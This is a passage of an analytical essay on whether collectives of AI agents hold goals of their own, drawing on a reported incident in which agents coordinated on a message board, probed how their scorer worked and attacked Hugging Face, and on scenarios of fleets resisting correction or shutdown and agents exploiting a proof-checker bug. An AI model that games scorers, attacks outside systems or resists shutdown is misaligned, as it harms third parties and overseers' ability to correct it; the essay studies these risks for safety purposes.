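This comparison is informal and was made after the fact. Jørgensen and colleagues would ask whether the one-agent model correctly predicts what happens when circumstances change. Circumstances changed early on July 9, when a volunteer tried to force a reset of its own system and never came back. Others posted warnings not to repeat the test, and the agents became much more cautious about forcing resets. The population adjusted to the loss of one member much as a person learns from a mistake, but a model of separate agents predicts the same adjustment if it includes the warnings each agent read.

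### What the board held

List and Pettit's conditions make the board itself worth examining. Messages on it certainly steered agents. One agent could email the owner of a private dataset and asked on the board for consent to do so. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it.

On July 13, an agent mistakenly posted a message under another agent's name and set off a response it had not intended. This accident came close to the experiment of editing a group's shared record, because a member changed its behavior based on what the board contained, regardless of who had written it. Several agents then began signing important messages cryptographically. However, the misattributed message set off only one response and did not redirect the whole population.

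Some aims on the board outlasted the agents that introduced them. On July 9 several agents near the end of their runs tried to find out how the scorer worked, but the project faded. PHASEONE[big] later read their reports and put a series of new agents in charge. After many failures on July 10, a volunteer obtained part of the answer with help from about half a dozen others. The record made this revival possible, but an agent still had to read it and care about the project.

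At about 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. By early that morning, all eleven agents that METR's analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone, and work on the attack fell sharply.

If the attack had been a goal of the whole group on the board, we might expect the remaining agents to fill the empty places, as Q's members did when an experimenter removed three of them. They did so only partly. Some continued the attack until Hugging Face locked them out on July 13, and a new coordinator appeared that day, but most of the effort went back to OpenAI's own systems. This is only weak evidence against a collective goal, because the shutdown removed many ordinary members along with the coordinators. METR also thinks the attack slowed because it had revealed little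 about the scorer.

A shared goal explains more of the record. The messages worked because agents understood them, including some that seemed to METR too terse to make sense on their own. METR suggests this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models doing similar tasks. Two agents appear to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. Their common background would have given the agents similar habits and ideas, and the board let them spread particular aims.

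Each agent wanted to pass its own task, though, so strictly speaking their goals were different, and they shared a means of achieving them. The wish to help the others is a better candidate for a goal that many of them shared. An agent also didn't have to be a copy of the research model to join in, since agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol used the board and attacked Hugging Face too.

### Whether the board became an entity of its own

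Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, gives the group a larger role. He distinguishes the message board, which only stores messages, from "the Board", a social entity that the agents created by using it. The Board emerged without anyone designing it, persisted as members came and went, contained different roles, and had authority in the sense that agents treated its demands as reasons to act. Grinbaum calls this self-transcendence, meaning that the agents together produce an order that then constrains them as if from outside. He does not claim that the Board meets all the conditions for a group agent.

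The title refers to an ancient Jewish text in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon because their leader is afraid of being punished alone. Grinbaum argues that PHASEONE[big] was "not the sovereign author of the collective project", though he thinks people will be tempted to retell the agents' gradual organization as a founding act like the angels' oath, with PHASEONE[big] as the leader.

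METR's evidence supports him on this point. PHASEONE[big] sent roughly 20 per cent of all assignments on July 9 but only about 5 per cent by July 11. PHASEONE10841 appears to have started the search for access to Hugging Face, and other agents coordinated the attack. PHASEONE[big] gave some orders for it, then seemed to lose interest when the results did not help with its own plan. The agents also had no founding act. The first post was a plea for help, and another, less popular board was already about five hours old. But the lack of a single author does not show that the Board was the author, since many agents could have written the project together.

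Grinbaum's account of where the order came from is less secure. He says the agents knew words such as "team", "veto" and "commitment" only from text and had never taken part in the practices they describe. But OpenAI trained the research model to collaborate, partly while agents were using an earlier message board. Some of what looks like a new social order may have been a habit from training.

As evidence of the Board's authority, Grinbaum relies on an agent called KAM1196A. It had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, and reasoned, "We should obey collective." It then tried to delay. When another agent reminded it of its promise, it concluded, "We'll honor." METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment, but the exchange shows an agent treating the group's expectations as a reason to act.

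But that reason was part of KAM1196A's own thinking. An agent can obey what it takes to be the will of a collective even if the collective has no will. Grinbaum compares the Board to queues and markets, which also constrain the people in them. A queue has no goal, so the Board could have had all the authority he describes without having one either. He is right that an agent's original task does not fully explain what it did. But Rupert would reply that the task and the messages the agent had read may together explain it fully, without a further entity.

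### Questions the records leave open

Grinbaum's evidence comes from METR's report, so the two do not independently confirm each other. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and warns that the model may have made their coordination look more impressive than it was. The agents' written reasoning may also not reflect what caused their behaviour.

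The published accounts of the training do not settle whether OpenAI ever rewarded groups of these agents for joint results. To find out whether the board held a goal, researchers would have to intervene, for example by removing only the coordinators or by planting a false assignment and watching how far it spread. METR did not have access to the research model to run its own experiments. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the model, and does not allow its own researchers to use it.

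## What each answer means for misalignment risk

Knowing whether a collective represents a goal helps developers predict what it will do in new conditions and choose a correction that might work. Misalignment is a mismatch between what AI systems do or aim at and what people want from them. Most work on misalignment concerns single systems, but some researchers have asked how a collective might become misaligned as a whole.

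### The worry about group agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) calls behaviour emergent if a system of many parts shows it and no part shows it alone. It distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent goals. In its example of an emergent capability, one AI tool plans experiments, another predicts the properties of molecules, and a third makes chemicals. A workflow that joins them might be able to design a dangerous compound, which none of them could do alone. The paper's example of emergent goals is a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only filters out unwanted posts or tries to keep users engaged, but together they might steadily shift users' political views.

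Hammond and colleagues use Dennett's notion of a goal. They add that gaining power, surviving or beating other groups could be useful to a collective even if it isn't useful to the members individually. For example, agents that depend on one another to finish a task might together resist a shutdown that none of them would resist alone.

They called all this speculative. It was the only kind of risk in their report without a case study, and they knew of no example among advanced AI agents. The attack on Hugging Face has since shown that such agents can organize themselves without anyone planning it, but it did not show that the group had a goal of its own.

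Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, go further and suggest that future AI agents could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations. They cite List and Pettit for the idea that group agents may have beliefs and motives distinct from their members'. Developers could build such groups on purpose, or the groups could emerge from markets in AI services. If agents become more efficient by specializing, they will have to coordinate, and Genewein and colleagues think group agency could easily follow.

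Instrumental convergence is the tendency of a system to pursue certain subgoals whatever its final goal is. More energy and hardware help with almost any goal, and a system can't achieve its goal once it is shut down. This reasoning is usually about single AI systems, but it requires only a goal and enough foresight to see what would help achieve it. It therefore applies to a collective only if the collective itself represents a goal and what would help achieve it.

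### Four fleets with the same score

Suppose a developer trains four fleets of delivery robots on total deliveries, and all four do equally well. The first fleet has a joint state that represents total deliveries. The second has a joint target of empty shelves at the depot. In the third, each robot separately aims at total deliveries, and the group has no further goal. In the fourth, the robots follow tuned rules and represent no outcome for the fleet.

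| | In unfamiliar conditions | Resources and self-protection | When members are replaced | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective goal that matches the training objective | Finds new ways to deliver, at the expense of whatever the score left out | Likely if the fleet plans far enough ahead | The goal survives if newcomers respond to the same joint state | Change what the score counts, and retrain |
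| Collective proxy goal | Pursues the wrong outcome with skill | Likely with enough foresight, with an added reason to resist correction | The goal survives in the same way | Edit the record if there is one, and retrain where the proxy and deliveries come apart |
| Goal shared by members only | Members may all make the same mistake, or fail to coordinate | Likely if members plan, though each may give itself up for the total | The goal leaves with the members that hold it | Correct the model that the members run on |
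| Design-like pattern | The rules carry on, whether or not they still work | Only as a fixed habit | The pattern lasts only if newcomers follow compatible rules | Change the selection pressure or the surroundings |

Real collectives may combine these cases, and a group that is not very capable will do less of everything in the table.

### When the collective goal matches the score

A fleet that represents total deliveries can adapt to many changes. If a flood closes the usual bridge, it will look for another route, because the route was only a means of making deliveries. But the training objective may not capture everything the developer wants. If the score never counted noise, the fleet has no reason to prefer a quiet route to one that wakes residents at night.

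Whether such a fleet seeks resources depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose it delivers 1,000 parcels a day. It could spend one day taking over another company's chargers, delivering nothing, and then deliver 1,050 a day. It would deliver 700 fewer parcels over a week, but 450 more over 30 days. A fleet that plans only a week ahead would leave the chargers alone. Genewein and colleagues mention "myopic" AI, whose goals concern only the near future, as a possible way to avoid resource seeking and self-preservation, at least to some degree. The ten-agent collective R, which kept only moves that immediately raised its score, would not take the chargers either.

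The fleet has reason to protect its joint state and its ability to act on that state, but it has no reason to protect any particular robot. It might accept the loss of any one robot and still work around an attempt to change its target. An inspector who tested each robot separately for self-protection might find none.

Replacing robots does not remove the goal if the goal is stored in a shared record and the new robots respond to that record as the old ones did. If the goal is instead a balance of small preferences across the fleet, it may survive replacing a few robots at a time, but probably not replacing most of them at once.

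Editing the record would redirect the fleet, but in this case the record already holds what training put there, and the fault is in the score. The developer has to decide what else the score should count and retrain the fleet, and until then someone has to be able to stop it. Genewein and colleagues point to work on agents that cooperate with correction or are indifferent to interruption, but caution that these results are largely theoretical. A group adds a difficulty because if one robot accepts a stop order, the others may take over its parcels and carry on, so the order has to reach whatever steers the group.

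### When the goal is a proxy

The fleet that aims at empty shelves may be just as resourceful, which makes it more dangerous. If lorries restock the depot all day, the fleet can never deliver fast enough to clear the shelves, so it might block the lorries. Deliveries would then stop, even though the robots still worked together just as well.

The general reasons for seeking resources also apply to the goal of having empty shelves. But that goal is fully met once the shelves are empty, so the fleet would gain little from chargers it did not need. It could still have reason to guard the shelves against anyone who might refill them.

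The fleet also has a stronger reason to resist correction. A developer who learns that it is blocking lorries will want to change its target, and the changed fleet would no longer keep the shelves empty. Only a fleet that could anticipate the developer's plans would act on this reason. But Genewein and colleagues expect pressure to make AI systems more autonomous, because human feedback is slow and expensive. They say that systems rely more on their internal objectives when they are corrected less often.

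Replacing the robots at the depot gate would not stop the blocking, because new robots that read the same record would take it over, much as the members of Q refilled job A in the ten-agent example. More training in the old towns would not help either, since the shelves always emptied there when deliveries went well. The developer has to train the fleet where successful deliveries and empty shelves do not always occur together, for example in towns with constant restocking.

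If there is a record and the developer can find it, editing it is quicker. Hammond and colleagues warn that methods for reading a single agent's goals might not transfer easily to a group. Deleting the record is less reliable than editing it, because robots whose habits once produced such a record may produce another. Splitting the fleet is also uncertain, because although it would break a target that depended on the balance of preferences across all the robots, each half could take a copy of a written target.

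### When only the members have the goal

If each robot separately aims at total deliveries, a new town may expose a weakness they all share. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* describes how a single unusual case can make every agent in a "monoculture" fail at once, each confident in the same wrong conclusion. An observer can easily mistake this for genuine agreement.

Suppose three robots check whether a street is safe, and each misses one danger in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given danger one time in a thousand. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, all three will miss it one time in ten. The robots may also fail to coordinate, like the pair that settled on the worse of two depots.

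Each robot has the usual reasons to seek resources, but it would use them for the total. It would give up its charging slot to a fuller robot, and it would not resist being scrapped if a better robot replaced it. But it would have reason to resist a plan to shut down the whole fleet. If the robots can plan and expect the others to do their part, they may protect the group as stubbornly as a group with a goal of its own would.

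The difference appears when the members change. If the developer replaces half the robots with others that have a different aim, half the fleet stops pursuing deliveries. The new robots might still pick up the old aim from messages. Genewein and colleagues consider how to defend groups against "persuasion cascades", in which agents talk one another into something, an open problem.

Wiping the shared records would make the robots less efficient but would not change their aims. The remedy is to correct the robots themselves, which is easier if they all run on one model, because the developer can retrain it once and restart every copy. Splitting the fleet into teams that cannot communicate makes large joint actions harder, although copies that reason alike may still act in parallel.

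### When there is no goal

A fleet with only tuned rules will not look for another way across the river unless one of its rules happens to lead it there, so the robots may queue at the flooded bridge. Such clumsy failures can still do a lot of damage. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) considers an electricity grid where trading agents act like a herd and make the market volatile, and where agents collude without any explicit agreement. Neither pattern requires the group to have a goal of its own.

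Following rules can also look like resource seeking. If every robot charges whenever a slot is free, a fleet in a town with few chargers will occupy all of them. Locking the chargers would stop this, whereas a fleet that sought electricity as a means to an end would look for another socket. Self-protection can also arise without a goal if selection continues after the developer releases the fleets. If fleets that are hard to switch off stay in service longer, and developers copy the fleets in service, later fleets will be harder to switch off, even if none of them represents its own survival.

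The pattern depends on every robot following compatible rules. A new robot with a different rule for junctions can disrupt the whole fleet, even if it performs better on its own.

Here the developer has no target to edit and no individual robot's aim to correct. The developer can instead train the fleet in more varied conditions, so that selection keeps rules that work in them, or change the surroundings, for example by adding chargers. Splitting the group helps if the problem comes from too many robots doing the same thing at once.

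### Harm without a collective goal

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells a story in which AI destroys humanity although no single agent is the cause. Companies adopt AI software that manages their staff, because those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until they can operate without people. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. In one version managers lose their jobs first, in another engineers do, and in another the banks automate instead of falling behind. Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives them all.

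Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It continues even if someone interferes with one participant, and it does not much matter who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and different people may lead at different times.

The walkers presumably all know where they are going, so they have a shared goal. Competition between companies doesn't require one. It resembles selection because it keeps fast producers and removes slow ones, but it acts on single companies. Nobody has compared whole networks of automated companies and kept the best, so the network in Critch's story has no group-level maximand either. A process can survive the loss of its members for different reasons, so its survival alone is weak evidence of a collective goal.

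*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about the economy, culture and the state. It argues that these systems serve people fairly well today partly because they need people to run. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, and even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. If AI systems did this work, the people in charge would have less reason to keep everyone else well off. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

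Attempts to fix one social system can weaken another. If governments hand out the wealth that AI produces to replace lost wages, citizens come to depend on governments that no longer depend on them. This can happen even if each AI system follows its own instructions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk with no single agent behind it.

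*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Competition may also work more slowly than Critch's story suggests. Suppose one company reinvests all its income and grows 10,000-fold. A rival spends 5 per cent of its income on people's needs, and its growth rate is 5 per cent lower as a result. In the same time, the rival grows by a factor of 10,000^0.95, or about 6,300. It ends up a little over a third smaller than its competitor, which is hardly enough to drive it out of business. But this calculation leaves out theft, war and lobbying, through which competition might do more harm.

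Even if such scenarios are only partly right, a developer who finds no collective goal cannot conclude that the collective is safe.

### Whether aligning every member is enough

Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not prevent this kind of harm. Suppose that ten companies use the same road, and each has an AI agent that serves it faithfully. Adding a van earns a company 10 but slows the traffic, which costs each of the other nine companies 2. Every agent adds a van because its own company gains from it. Each company then gains 10 and loses 18, even though no agent has acted against its company and the agents have no collective goal.

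If each agent served all ten companies, none would add a van, because a van brings in 10 and costs the others 18. But agents with a common aim can still settle on the worse depot, or vote on premises and reach a conclusion that all of them reject. A group can also produce a good result without good members. Kulveit and colleagues note that coffee reaches consumers through the work of countless people who mostly act out of self-interest.

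Genewein and colleagues report a case study in which well-behaved AI agents failed to stop others from cheating. The group had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the automated proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents tried to alert the conference organizers and finally staged a boycott. The researchers who ran the study thought these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish cheaters or call in the experimenters. Aligning more of the members might have helped, but so would better rules for the group. Genewein and colleagues list as an open question how to steer such groups, either directly or by designing the markets they work in.

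### Whether the difference matters if only behaviour does harm

Someone might object that goals do no harm in themselves. If robots block lorries at a gate, the shortages are the same whether the robots were pursuing a shared target or following a fixed rule. On this view, safety researchers should watch what collectives do and leave questions about their inner states to philosophers.

This is right in an emergency. If a fleet is blocking a hospital, its developer should stop the robots first and ask why they did it later. But the developer would also like to anticipate the problem, and behaviour in training may give no warning, since all four fleets delivered the same number of parcels. After the emergency, the developer has to choose a repair, and one that works on one fleet may do nothing to another. For example, editing a record won't redirect robots that follow fixed rules and never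 read it.

A defender of Dennett's view can fairly answthat behaviour includes what a fleet would do in a new town or after an edit to its record. If two fleets would react alike to every change, including every attempted repair, a safety researcher would gain nothing by asking which of them has a goal. But researchers can't try every change, and some changes, such as an attempt to shut down a very capable collective that resists, may be too dangerous to try. Looking inside a collective helps researchers predict how it would respond to these untried changes.

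### Which mistake costs more

A developer who wrongly sees a collective goal may search for a goal that does not exist and overlook the rule or the competition that causes the harm. Critch declines to treat the processes he describes as agents because he expects that doing so would cause more confusion than it is worth. Talking about what "the swarm" wanted can also draw attention away from the company that built it. If a developer instead misses a real collective goal, they may replace members and repeat the old training while the collective keeps pursuing that goal, perhaps with growing resources.

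Let *p* be the probability that the collective has a goal of its own, *M* the cost of missing it, and *F* the cost of wrongly assuming one. It is then better to assume a goal if

***p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F***

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *p* has to be above 50 per cent. If missing a goal is 49 times as bad as the other mistake, *p* only has to be above 2 per cent.

For a parcel fleet that anyone can switch off, missing a collective goal is probably about as bad as assuming one that isn't there, since the developer would soon notice either mistake and could correct it. Missing a goal is much worse if the collective is capable and hard to stop, because the developer may be unable to correct the mistake. In that case, it makes sense to assume the collective has a goal until tests suggest otherwise.

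Many precautions are useful whether or not the group has a goal of its own, such as being able to stop all members at once and testing the group under changed conditions. Hammond and colleagues expect the tools for monitoring collective agents to overlap substantially with those for monitoring large networks of agents. Assuming that the group has a goal does harm mainly if it leads people to neglect other remedies. Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing revenue from AI, though they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps because companies would have strong reasons to get around them. They also suggest tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make, which could help people detect a loss of human influence even if every search for a collective goal had found nothing.
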